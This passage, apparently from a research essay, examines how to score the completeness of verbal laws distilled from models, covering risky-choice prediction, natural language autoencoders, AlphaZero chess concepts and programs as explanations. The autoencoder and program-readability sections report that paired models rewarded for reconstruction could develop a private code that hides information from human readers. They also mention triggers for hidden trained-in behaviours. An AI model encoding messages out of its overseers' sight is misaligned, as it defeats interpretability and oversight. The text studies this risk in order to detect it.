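Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 would raise the score for the string functions by 22 points with the same descriptions. A researcher who also revised the descriptions could mistake the revision for the cause of the improvement. The difference between the two models is much smaller for concept detectors, which require general knowledge rather than careful work with letters.

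These are different models, and an update to a single model may have a smaller effect. It may also be harder to notice, because a company can change a model without changing its name. The company can also withdraw the model entirely. Schwettmann and colleagues gave this as one reason for not using GPT-4 to score the benchmark, along with its price. They trained the open model Vicuna to score it instead and published the weights so that others could repeat the scoring exactly. They also had people score a sample of GPT-4's descriptions. The people's scores for individual functions had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the trained model's, which gives some assurance that the model hadn't learned to read descriptions differently from people.

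A frozen scoring model eventually becomes outdated, and researchers will want a better one. Before switching, they can score the same laws on the same cases with both models. In the notation used earlier, with $I_{\text{old}}$ and $I_{\text{new}}$ for the two interpreters of a law $h$, the change due to the update is

$$\text{fidelity}(h, I_{\text{new}}) - \text{fidelity}(h, I_{\text{old}})$$

The comparison should include a few laws known to be correct. If their scores also rise, the new model is probably applying rules more accurately. If their scores stay the same while the score of one vague law changes, the new model may be interpreting that law differently, and the individual predictions will show in which cases. Researchers can make this comparison only if they saved the old model's individual predictions as well as the average, or can still run the old model.

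The same precaution applies to any program that calls a language model, such as FIND's detector for road transport. Replacing Vicuna with a newer model could change the value for "scooter" even if the code stayed the same.

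## Can a verbal law be complete?

An error rate alone doesn't show how much a law leaves out, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give the example of a forecast that is right 55% of the time. This would be a striking success for the movement of a share price and a dismal failure for the movement of the Earth. They therefore compare a theory's error with the error of a naive rule, such as guessing at random, and with the lowest error that anyone could achieve from the same information:

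$$\kappa = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{law}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{min}}}$$

The result, $\kappa$, is the law's completeness. It is 0 if the law predicts only as well as the naive rule, 1 if it predicts as well as possible, and negative if it predicts worse than the naive rule.

In an early example, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017) used 21,975 sequences of eight coin flips made up by 471 people, and tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. People imitating chance switch between heads and tails slightly too often. Predicting a 50% chance of heads every time gives a mean squared error of 0.250, and existing theories of how people misjudge randomness reduced it to 0.249. To find the lowest achievable error, the researchers used a lookup table that recorded how often heads followed each possible sequence of seven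 flips. Its error was 0.243, so the theories had captured only about 15% of the predictable variation.

Earlier researchers had known roughly which features mattered but had not combined them well, and this accounted for most of the missing 85%. When Kleinberg and colleagues gave standard learning algorithms those features, the algorithms performed nearly as well as the lookup table. Verbal laws are likely to have the same weakness, since a sentence can easily name a feature but seldom specifies how much it counts.

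A lookup table works only if the data contain many observations of each distinct input. No chest X-ray appears twice, so a researcher has to use the best available network's error as a stand-in for the lowest achievable error. If a better predictor is possible, this substitution makes every law look more complete than it is. The problem disappears when the target is the teacher model's own output. A network without random steps always gives the same output for the same input, so $E_{\text{min}}$ is zero and completeness is $1 - E_{\text{law}}/E_{\text{naive}}$.

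### Laws that rule nothing out

A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, is a formula for how people value gambles. It multiplies a subjective value for each outcome by a subjective weight for its probability, then adds the results. Fudenberg and colleagues found a later version of it 95% complete at predicting the guaranteed amount of money that people consider as good as a given lottery.

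Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, asked whether the formula would have fitted other data equally well. They generated random sets of answers, subject only to basic conditions such as that people prefer more money to less, and fitted the formula to each set. For one made-up set $f$, they calculated

$$\delta_f = \frac{d(\text{theory}, f)}{d(\text{naive}, f)}$$

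where $d$ measures how far the predictions are from the made-up answers after the theory's parameters have taken their best values. The average of $\delta_f$ over many random sets is the theory's restrictiveness. It is 0 for a theory that can fit everything and 1 for a theory that never improves on the naive rule.

Prospect theory was not very restrictive, even though this version has only three adjustable numbers, so its good fit to data from real people is weaker evidence than it seems. By contrast, a model of how people play simple games they haven't played before fitted most of the made-up data badly and the real data much better, which suggests that it captures a real regularity.

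A verbal law can fit far more results than a formula with three parameters. Suppose that people choose between a certain $27 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The law "people weigh the appeal of a sure thing against the chance of a big win" fits whichever option most people choose, because either the sure thing or the big win can be given as the reason. The law "people choose the option with the higher average payoff" predicts that people will take the gamble, which pays $31.70 on average, and is wrong if they don't.

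A researcher can detect a verbal law that rules nothing out by scoring it on altered data. The researcher swaps the answers, so that the share of people who took the gamble becomes the share who took the sure amount. They then give the scoring model some of the altered cases as examples, tell it to follow the law, and score its predictions on the rest. The law about average payoffs should now do badly. If the law about weighing one appeal against another scores as well as before, it rules nothing out, and the predictions are coming from the examples.

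This test requires giving examples to the scoring model. Without them, a model with extensive prior knowledge of people may predict real choices well under almost any law, then fail on the altered choices because they contradict that knowledge. The elastic law would then look both complete and restrictive. To detect this, the researcher has to run the scoring model without the law.

### Scoring a theory before fitting it

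Both measures score the version of a theory that fits best. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, objects that people rarely hold a theory in that form. They also have opinions about which parameter values are plausible, and those opinions are part of what the theory predicts. Einsiedler therefore draws parameter values at random from a distribution chosen in advance, and uses the average error of the resulting rules $f$:

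$$\kappa^{\text{prob}} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - \mathbb{E}_f[E(f)]}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{min}}}$$

The test data came from 179 people in Zurich who valued 25 lotteries with two prizes each. The naive rule predicts the midpoint between the prizes. Besides prospect theory, the comparison included expected utility, which uses the true probabilities, and disappointment aversion, which adjusts the weight of the better prize:

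| Theory | Fitted to the data | Values from earlier research | Any permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.972 | 0.641 | −0.495 |
| Expected utility | 0.616 | 0.521 | −0.209 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.626 | 0.020 | −0.827 |

A third of prospect theory's completeness came from fitting its parameters to these people. With parameter values drawn evenly from the permitted range, all three theories did worse than the midpoint.

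The figures also depend heavily on the naive rule. Predicting a lottery's average payoff has a completeness of 0.493 here. If that were the naive rule, prospect theory's completeness would fall only from 0.972 to (0.972 − 0.493)/(1 − 0.493) ≈ 0.94, but expected utility's would fall from 0.616 to about 0.24.

Einsiedler also measured the restrictiveness of a qualitative claim, that people never value a lottery below one that is clearly worse. On a scale where 1 is the most extreme single prediction, the claim scored 0.046. None of 1,000 random sets of valuations obeyed it exactly, but all of them were close to a set that did. Prospect theory's formula scored 0.140, and the rule that people value a lottery at its average payoff scored 0.484. This last rule shows that a verbal law can be restrictive, because it fits in a short sentence and still specifies one number for each lottery.

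The probabilistic measure suits verbal laws well if readings of the text replace parameter values. On the seven words used earlier to test the road-transport rule, always predicting a high output gets three wrong. Two of the three readings of the rule each get one word wrong, so their completeness is (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. The other gets none wrong, so its completeness is 1. A researcher who picks the best reading after seeing the outputs can report a completeness of 1, while someone who receives only the sentence, and is equally likely to read it in any of the three ways, can expect 0.78.

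### Predicting how people choose between gambles

Risky choice is a good subject for comparing words with formulas because it has decades of theories and a great deal of data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) presented more than 240,000 human judgments on over 13,000 choices between two gambles. The task is to predict what share of people choose each option.

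In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on about 90% of such problems and tested them on the other 1,462. One copy had to reason in English before giving its percentages, and was rewarded more the closer they came to the real ones. Another copy learned to give the percentages directly. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues quote results from an earlier study of the same collection for the best neural network and for a version of prospect theory in which neural networks supply some of the components.

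Calculating completeness also requires the error of a naive rule, such as predicting 50% every time, which Zhu and colleagues don't report. The table uses an assumed value of 0.05, which would mean that the real shares typically differ from 50% by about 22 percentage points. It also includes two other values to show how much completeness depends on this assumption. It uses the best network's error in place of the lowest achievable error.

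| Predictor | Test error | κ if naive error is 0.03 | κ if 0.05 | κ if 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory with neural components | 0.0204 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Language model, words first | 0.0148 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Language model, no words | 0.0144 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Best network | 0.0113 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The order is the same in every column, and the difference between the two language models is small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning in words first therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all.

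The comparison with the other two rows is less reliable, because the earlier study may have used different test problems. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) shows how much such details matter. On 48 other problems, prospect theory had an error of 0.0198 in a version that allows for randomness in people's choices and 0.1406 in one that doesn't.

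The best network may be close to the true limit. The collection has about 18 judgments per problem. If the true share is 70%, chance alone produces an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3/18 ≈ 0.012, about as large as the network's entire error. This estimate is rough because it treats every judgment as a single independent choice.

Plonsky and colleagues also ran a contest whose winning entry gave a learning algorithm two kinds of information, which they call "insights" and "foresights". Insights are qualitative tendencies, such as disliking losses more than one likes equal gains. Foresights are the numerical predictions of a model that combines several tendencies. When the researchers removed either kind, the algorithm's predictions got worse. Its final predictions correlated at 0.963 with those of the numerical model it had started from. The insights in this test were numerical features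 rather than sentences, so the result doesn't directly compare natural language with equations or programs. But like the coin-flip study, it suggests that naming the right tendencies is only part of a complete law.

### Words written afresh for each case

Zhu and colleagues' model has a completeness of 0.91, but it writes new reasoning for every problem, so the score doesn't mean that anyone has a verbal law that is 91% complete. The reasoning usually runs to 500 to 650 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, which comes to roughly 840,000 tokens to predict one percentage for each of the 1,462 test problems. By description length this is a very poor summary, and it contains no single text that a person could use on the next problem.

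Training also adjusted about 81 million of the model's parameters, which can hold a lot of knowledge that never appears in the reasoning. The copy that gave its percentages directly had the same number of adjustable parameters and predicted as well without writing out any reasoning. With a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, direct training reduced the error to 0.0162, but the version that reasoned first ended at 0.0526 and failed to work out and compare the average payoffs in its reasoning.

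The words do affect the predictions, as Zhu and colleagues showed by swapping them. They removed the final percentages from each piece of reasoning, gave the rest to the other model, and had that model complete the prediction:

| Model making the prediction | With its own words | With the other model's words |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
| After training | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

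The prediction error depends much more on which model wrote the reasoning than on which model reads it. The untrained model predicts almost as well as prospect theory with neural components when it is given the trained model's reasoning. Reasoning from the copies trained without words does not produce this improvement.

This is good evidence that the text contains useful information about each problem, but that information may be little more than the answer. The researchers removed only the formatted percentages at the end, and the trained model's reasoning often includes a step that draws a conclusion from the earlier ones. A reader who is told that "a clear majority will prefer B" doesn't need a theory of human choice to predict the result. The swap also doesn't show how the trained model would do without any reasoning. Bad reasoning raised its error to 0.0695, but misleading text can do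 more harm than having no text.

The missing control is the scoring model's accuracy without the text. Let $E_0$ be its error when it sees only the case. The law's own contribution is then

$$c = \frac{E_0 - E_{\text{law}}}{E_0 - E_{\text{min}}}$$

which is completeness with the scoring model itself as the naive rule. Suppose that a strong model has an error of 0.0160 without a law and 0.0148 with one. The completeness is still 0.91 on the assumption above, but the law's contribution is only 0.0012/0.0047, or about 0.26. The rest was already in the scoring model. For Zhu and colleagues' untrained model, one can use its error with its own words as a rough substitute for $E_0$, and the trained model's words then contribute (0.0694 − 0.0212)/(0.0694 − 0.0113) ≈ 0.83. That is a high figure, though for words specific to each case.

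A researcher could test a real verbal law this way by writing one text, keeping it fixed, and having the same scoring model predict every problem with and without it. A third run with an equally long text on another subject would help, since adding any text to a prompt can change a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the ideas in the trained model's reasoning, and the most common were average payoff (6,495 times), aversion to risk (5,210), aversion to losses (1,676) and a preference for certainty (1,453). One could condense these into a candidate law such as "most people take the higher average payoff, but some prefer a smaller amount that is certain or avoids a loss". This sentence leaves out how many people "some" are, so its completeness would probably be far below 0.91.

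Zhu and colleagues used altered data for a different purpose. They retrained the model on sets of artificial choices. One set always favored the option with the higher average payoff, and another usually favored the option with fewer possible outcomes. The model learned to predict the new choices, and its reasoning changed to match, with more references to average payoffs or to complexity. When trained on random data, it predicted 50% for every problem and wrote gibberish. These results show that the reasoning responds to the data, but it still mentioned risk aversion when the artificial choosers had none, so some of it was irrelevant to the predictions. To measure restrictiveness, the researchers would have had to take the reasoning written for real people's choices and score it on the artificial ones.

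Zhu and colleagues expect such training to bring out theories that the language model already contains. A model trained only on texts from before prospect theory would probably not have discovered the theory this way. This is a limitation for microscope AI, where the goal is to write down something that nobody knows yet.

### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to measure how much of a language model's internal state can be put into words. They used the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at one layer for each token it reads. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in fewer than 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model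 under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

If $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt version and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the share of the variance recovered is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

This is completeness, with the average activation as the naive prediction and zero as the lowest achievable error. It already includes the no-text control, because the reconstructor sees only the description and could do no better without it than predict the average.

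The verbalizer and reconstructor are first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which is enough to recover 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, while the reconstructor keeps learning from those descriptions. The finished systems for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variance. Progress was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes much more training than the last.

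The reward does not require a description to mean what it seems to mean, so the two models could develop a private code, for example one based on odd word choices or the order of the points. In some early runs without the first stage, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore tested the finished systems by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, all of which preserve the meaning. Each change lowered the variance recovered only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on. Removing contradictions or cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also remove information.

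A code based on spelling, word order or particular English words would not have survived these tests, but one based on content might have, and the descriptions do contain false content. One description said that a passage about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to extract and check the descriptions' claims. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

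When the researchers deleted claims one at a time and rebuilt the activation, they found that true claims helped reconstruction most, but that false claims related to the subject helped more than unrelated ones. For example, a reference to the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the passage concerns Korean history. So recovering 70% of the variance doesn't mean that 70% of the statements are true, and the reward does little to discourage invented details that fit the subject. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for their themes. They could check only claims about the input text, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was "thinking".

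Other experiments tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet in which "grab it" leads to "rabbit", and the description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the model then ended the line with a mouse rhyme.

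The descriptions also led to a more general hypothesis about why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the reply began. The researchers found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and later found such examples in the data.

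In this last case, each description concerns one activation, just as each piece of Zhu and colleagues' reasoning concerns one problem. People had to generalize from the descriptions and test the result to reach a law that covers many cases, namely that Opus 4.6 represents a user's supposed native language before switching to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the descriptions record what an activation contains at one point and can't show what algorithm the model runs.

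It is unclear why 20% to 40% of the variance is missing. Longer training might recover some of it. The model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone trained into it, even though other methods can detect the trigger. The missing part may matter less than its size suggests. The system for Opus 4.6 recovered less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained particular known information.

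### "Other things being equal"

Philosophers say that a law with unlisted exceptions, such as "birds fly", holds *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal"). Another such law is that people prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Most people would turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100, but people also buy lottery tickets that cost more than their average payoff. If a defender of the law can always reply that other things weren't equal, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against the law.

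Marc Lange stated the dilemma in 1993. A law is false without the clause allowing for exceptions, but with it the law may mean only that something happens except when it doesn't. Physics has the same problem, since the law for how much a metal bar expands when heated fails if someone is hammering on one end. Lange replied that people who work in a field learn which excuses are acceptable, so the clause has a definite meaning for them even though they can't list them all. For a distilled law, the scoring model therefore has to judge the exceptions as well as interpret the vague terms. But even an expert's training won't settle every unforeseen case, because of open texture.

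Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a stricter condition in 1995. Anyone who excuses an exception must be able to explain it by another factor that also explains something else. The fun of imagining a win could excuse the purchase of lottery tickets if it also explained, for example, why people enjoy following the draw. John Earman and John Roberts objected in 1999 that the condition is too easy to meet. "Other things being equal, spherical objects conduct electricity" would pass, because a wooden ball's molecular structure explains why it doesn't conduct and much else about it. They recommended that sciences other than fundamental physics report statistical relations in a specified population instead.

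Another reply, from Nancy Cartwright, is that such laws describe tendencies that are present even when something masks their effect. For example, gravity still pulls on a book that a table holds up. This gives the law content without requiring it to be true of every outcome. But predicting what people will do from a list of tendencies also requires knowing how they combine, which Plonsky and colleagues' numerical model specified.

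A researcher who scores a distilled law can avoid much of this dispute by settling the exceptions before looking at the outputs. Einsiedler requires a theory to declare its scope in advance, and gives it no credit for cases outside that scope. Suppose that a law has a completeness of 0.9 on 80% of cases and −0.5 on the other 20%, and that the researcher weights the two groups accordingly. Counting everything gives

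$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = 0.62$$

If the law lists the difficult cases as exceptions beforehand, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Its defenders can claim 0.9 if they instead drop those cases after seeing the failures.

The law doesn't need to list every exception for this, because the scoring model can mark the exceptional cases from the inputs alone. The researcher can then report the law's coverage separately, as with borderline cases. For example, "People prefer the sure amount, other things being equal" may cover most choices between gambles or hardly any, depending on how readily the scoring model marks other things as unequal.

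## Which medium people understand and can use

In most of the tests described so far, a computer or a language model applied the law. With microscope AI, people must also be able to apply it, because they make the decisions. Researchers can test this by giving people a learned strategy in some medium and measuring how well they predict or perform with it.

### Turning a discovered strategy into instructions

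One group of researchers uses machine learning to find good planning strategies and then tries to teach them to people. In the basic task, a diagram shows several paths with hidden rewards. A player can pay a small fee to reveal the reward at any location and has to find a good path without paying too often. The rewards vary most at the far ends of the paths, so looking there first works better, but people often don't.

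*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* describes one of the group's teaching methods, a computer tutor that gives feedback on each click without stating a rule. Another method turns the strategy into a flowchart. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) reports that flowcharts improved people's decisions more than training with feedback did. But flowcharts are slow to use because people have to think of a click themselves and then check whether it fits the strategy.

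In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do better when they know what to do first and what to do next. They gave 21 people a flowchart and 21 others a written instruction for the same strategy. Colours marked the relevant properties of each location, and participants only had to click as directed. The instruction was to click the locations marked green and orange until a +10 appeared, then those marked blue and pink. The last column shows 60 people from an earlier experiment who had no aid and were simply trying to score well:

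| | Flowchart | Instruction | No aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks that fit the strategy | 68.8% | 85.2% | 31% |
| Time to decide | 31.6 s | 21.0 s | not reported |
| Expected score | 5.5 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

People given the instruction were more accurate and faster than people given the flowchart, though the difference in score could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that words work better than symbols, because the flowchart also contained words, and the researchers, who wrote the instruction by hand, suspected that the flowchart was needlessly long and repetitive. The main difference was that the instruction put the steps in order. A program does this too, so the result may support using code as much as prose, at least for people who can read code.

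Becker and colleagues then automated the writing. Their algorithm converts the logic behind the flowchart into temporal logic, which can express that one thing holds until another happens. For the planning task the result was roughly

$$\text{reveal}(\text{farthest},\ \text{not yet seen})\ \ \mathbf{U}\ \ (\text{all farthest seen}\ \lor\ \text{last one was the best possible})$$

where $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". A dictionary of terms for each task turns the formula into English. The researchers chose the dictionary's wording in pilot studies, keeping the phrases that people followed best.

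They tested the English version with 109 people, giving it to about half of them. One task was to choose the cheapest of three mortgages after revealing up to three interest rates. Each mortgage had one rate for the first year, another for the next five years and another for the last 25. Because the last rate covers 25 of the 31 years, it nearly always decides which mortgage is cheapest, and the instruction was to reveal the longest-term rates first. People who had the instruction chose the cheapest mortgage 80.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the others. On the other task, planning a road trip, people with instructions averaged 276 points, compared with 237 for the others, although only half of the instructed group's clicks followed the strategy.

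The instruction stayed on the screen throughout, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that people may have obeyed it without understanding why it worked. Understanding matters when circumstances change. Someone who plans to repay the loan after six years should prefer the mortgage that starts at 0.5% to the one that starts at 2.5%, because it averages 1.33% over that time, compared with 1.67%. A person who had obeyed the instruction without understanding the strategy might not notice this.

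### Teaching chess concepts by example

The planning strategy can be stated in two sentences, but some of what a network learns may be much harder to state. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had developed by playing against itself and that people might not know.

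They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line. A concept is a vector $v$, with most of its entries at zero, for which

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{at every step } t$$

This yields many candidate concepts. The researchers used each one to pick out typical positions and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on them. They kept only the concepts that the weaker version could learn and use in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that patterns from human games could express just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

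Each remaining concept can be written exactly as a vector, but no player could use that vector during a game, because the layers in question have 16,384 components each. The researchers didn't try to describe the concepts in words either. They wanted to avoid the errors of automatic explanations, and they thought any verbal description would resemble familiar ideas because words are tied to those ideas.

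Instead they taught by example. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's best lines for those puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
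| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. This is encouraging, but no comparison group of grandmasters studied other positions from AlphaZero's games. In the equivalent test with the student network, it learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect surprising moves, although Schut and colleagues note that players at this level look for such moves anyway. The grandmasters may also have learned more than the count shows. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

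In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking a pawn move, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained in a sentence why provoking the pawn move was clever.

The single move was easy to explain in words, but the general concept was harder. The researchers describe it as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic goals and to prevent the opponent's plans, and they concede that this may not fully capture it. The description fits many good chess moves, so it rules out little. A grandmaster who read only that sentence might learn nothing from it, but the study didn't test this. It shows that examples can teach a concept without words or formulas, but not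 whether a better description would also have worked.

### Programs as explanations

*Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, 2016) was an early paper to argue for explaining networks to people in code. Researchers had been using decision trees, weighted sums and lists of rules, each of which suits some models and readers better than others. A program can express any of these or combine them. It can be short and approximate for a beginner or long and accurate for an expert. Many people already know how to read code, and engineers have tools for analysing it.

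The proposal was to explain one prediction at a time. For a model $f$ and a case $x$, a computer makes many randomly altered copies of $x$, called $Z$, and looks for the program

$$\hat p = \arg\min_p\ \mathcal{L}(f, p, Z, \Pi_x) + \Omega(p)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the program $p$ matches the model on the copies, and the weights $\Pi_x$ make copies close to $x$ count more. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. In the prototype, it was zero for programs with fewer than eight elements and infinite for longer ones, so the search considered only tiny programs.

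The program written for a decision tree trained on hospital readmissions was almost correct, but it did not check whether the patient was alive. Singh and colleagues printed several programs to show that they were readable and left user tests for later.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) ran such a test in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. They wrote a rule for driving a simulated car on a three-lane highway as a tree diagram, a paragraph, an indented text in simpler language, and a program of if-else statements. All four versions were complete and exact. Each of 231 online participants predicted the car's next moves in four short videos, then received one of the four versions and predicted again.

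People got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right with the tree than with the tidied text, and 1.1 more than with the paragraph. This is probably because a reader had to answer only three of the tree's seven questions to reach a prediction, whereas in a text the reader first has to find the relevant sentences. That would also help explain why the flowchart did worse in the planning experiment. The people observing the drivers had to work out what follows in a given situation, which takes one pass through a tree. The planners had to find their next click, and might have to go through the flowchart again for each click they considered.

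Only 46 of the 231 participants had any experience of computer science. The less experience participants had, the better the tidied text did compared with the tree and the program. One participant complained that the program had led to second-guessing, and another called it "functionally useless". Code is a good medium only if its readers are programmers, and even they may find a diagram of the same logic easier to follow.

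### Rebuilding a program from its description

Tests with people are slow and expensive. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a readability score that needs only language models. One model, the explainer, describes a program in plain English, under instructions to avoid jargon and not to go line by line. Another checks the description for jargon. A third, the reconstructor, receives the description and the rules of the programming language, and writes a program. For a program $\pi$ the score is

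$$\text{LINT}(\pi) = B\big(\pi,\ R(E(\pi))\big)$$

where $E$ is the explainer, $R$ is the reconstructor and $B$ measures how similarly the two programs behave, from 0 to 1. The reconstructor makes five attempts, and only the best one counts.

With GPT-4 in every role, ten ordinary programs for tasks such as sorting all scored 1. Programs for the same tasks, taken from a contest for unreadable code, all scored 0. One of these lists the subsets of a set, but GPT-4's description of it referred to items that are "greater than normal", a phrase with no clear meaning.

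The researchers also scored 20 machine-written programs for playing a simple strategy game, before and after adding lines that do nothing:

| Program compared with the original | Same action | Same match result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the original | 94% | 84% |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 87% | 71% |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 73% | 49% |
| Another of the 20, picked at random | 73% | 62% |

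The 73% in the last row is a better baseline than zero. Relative to it, the 94% corresponds to a completeness of (0.94 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.78. After 23 useless lines, the description predicted the program's actions no better than a different program from the same set did.

A high score shows that an English description can preserve most of what a program does, for a reader that knows as much as GPT-4. It doesn't show that a person could follow the program or apply the description. Bashir and colleagues point out that a language model may know far more about strategy games than the beginners the program is meant to teach. A program in a language unfamiliar to the model can also score badly even though its users understand it. Counting only the best attempt overstates how well the description works. If each attempt succeeds half the time, at least one of five succeeds 97% of the time, but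 a person may have to get it right on the first reading.

The researchers advise against training a system to maximize the score, because the explainer could learn to pass on the program in a form people can't interpret, much as a natural language autoencoder could develop a private code.

The score was tested only against deliberately obscured programs, with no human readers. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes the missing kind of check. It compares how simulated readers perform with how real ones perform on average across three tasks, including predicting a model's output from an explanation.

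### Explanations that only seem clear

In the driving study, participants rated the tidied text as more useful than the tree, although they predicted worse with it. But people don't always prefer prose. In *Why?* (2021), participants found pictures of an agent's behaviour much easier to process than text explanations, and many abandoned the tasks with text.

A preference for a less useful text is not yet misplaced confidence. To measure that, researchers have to ask people how sure they are of each prediction. Tambwekar and Gombolay did ask, on a five-point scale that they converted to numbers from 0.2 to 1. They added the number for each correct prediction, subtracted it for each wrong one, and compared the totals before and after the explanation:

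$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}$$

Here $c$ is the confidence and $\delta$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The tree raised this score by 2.5 points more than the tidied text did, and the program by 1.4 points more.

The score rewards justified confidence but can't isolate the unjustified kind. Someone who gets all four predictions right with the lowest confidence has a total of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Someone who gets three right with medium confidence and is completely sure of a wrong fourth has 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 as well. A better test for a distilled law would ask for a probability with each prediction and calculate

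$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average stated probability} - \text{share correct}$$

If prose raised the first term more than the second, it would be making people feel they understood more than they did. The driving study is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

Language models may also judge a text to be clear because it is fluent. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed that the most demanding standard for a learning system should be whether it makes people better at the task. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express this as the average score of people who study the system's explanation minus the average score of people who study only examples. Their system learned logic programs for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The best test comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test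 that separates four from four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates one from seven gives only 0.54 bits.

Language models turned the programs into prose, and other language models rated it higher than the hand-made explanations that had helped people learn in two earlier studies. The researchers then chose explanations from the best-rated quarter. For one of the three lessons, they had to reject other highly rated explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit.

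Of 144 participants, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also received the models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations by experts instead. They then solved problems about circuits, water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups didn't differ significantly on any of these. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the experts' explanations led to clearly better results on circuits, while the models' explanations were no better than examples and feedback alone. This result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs repeating.

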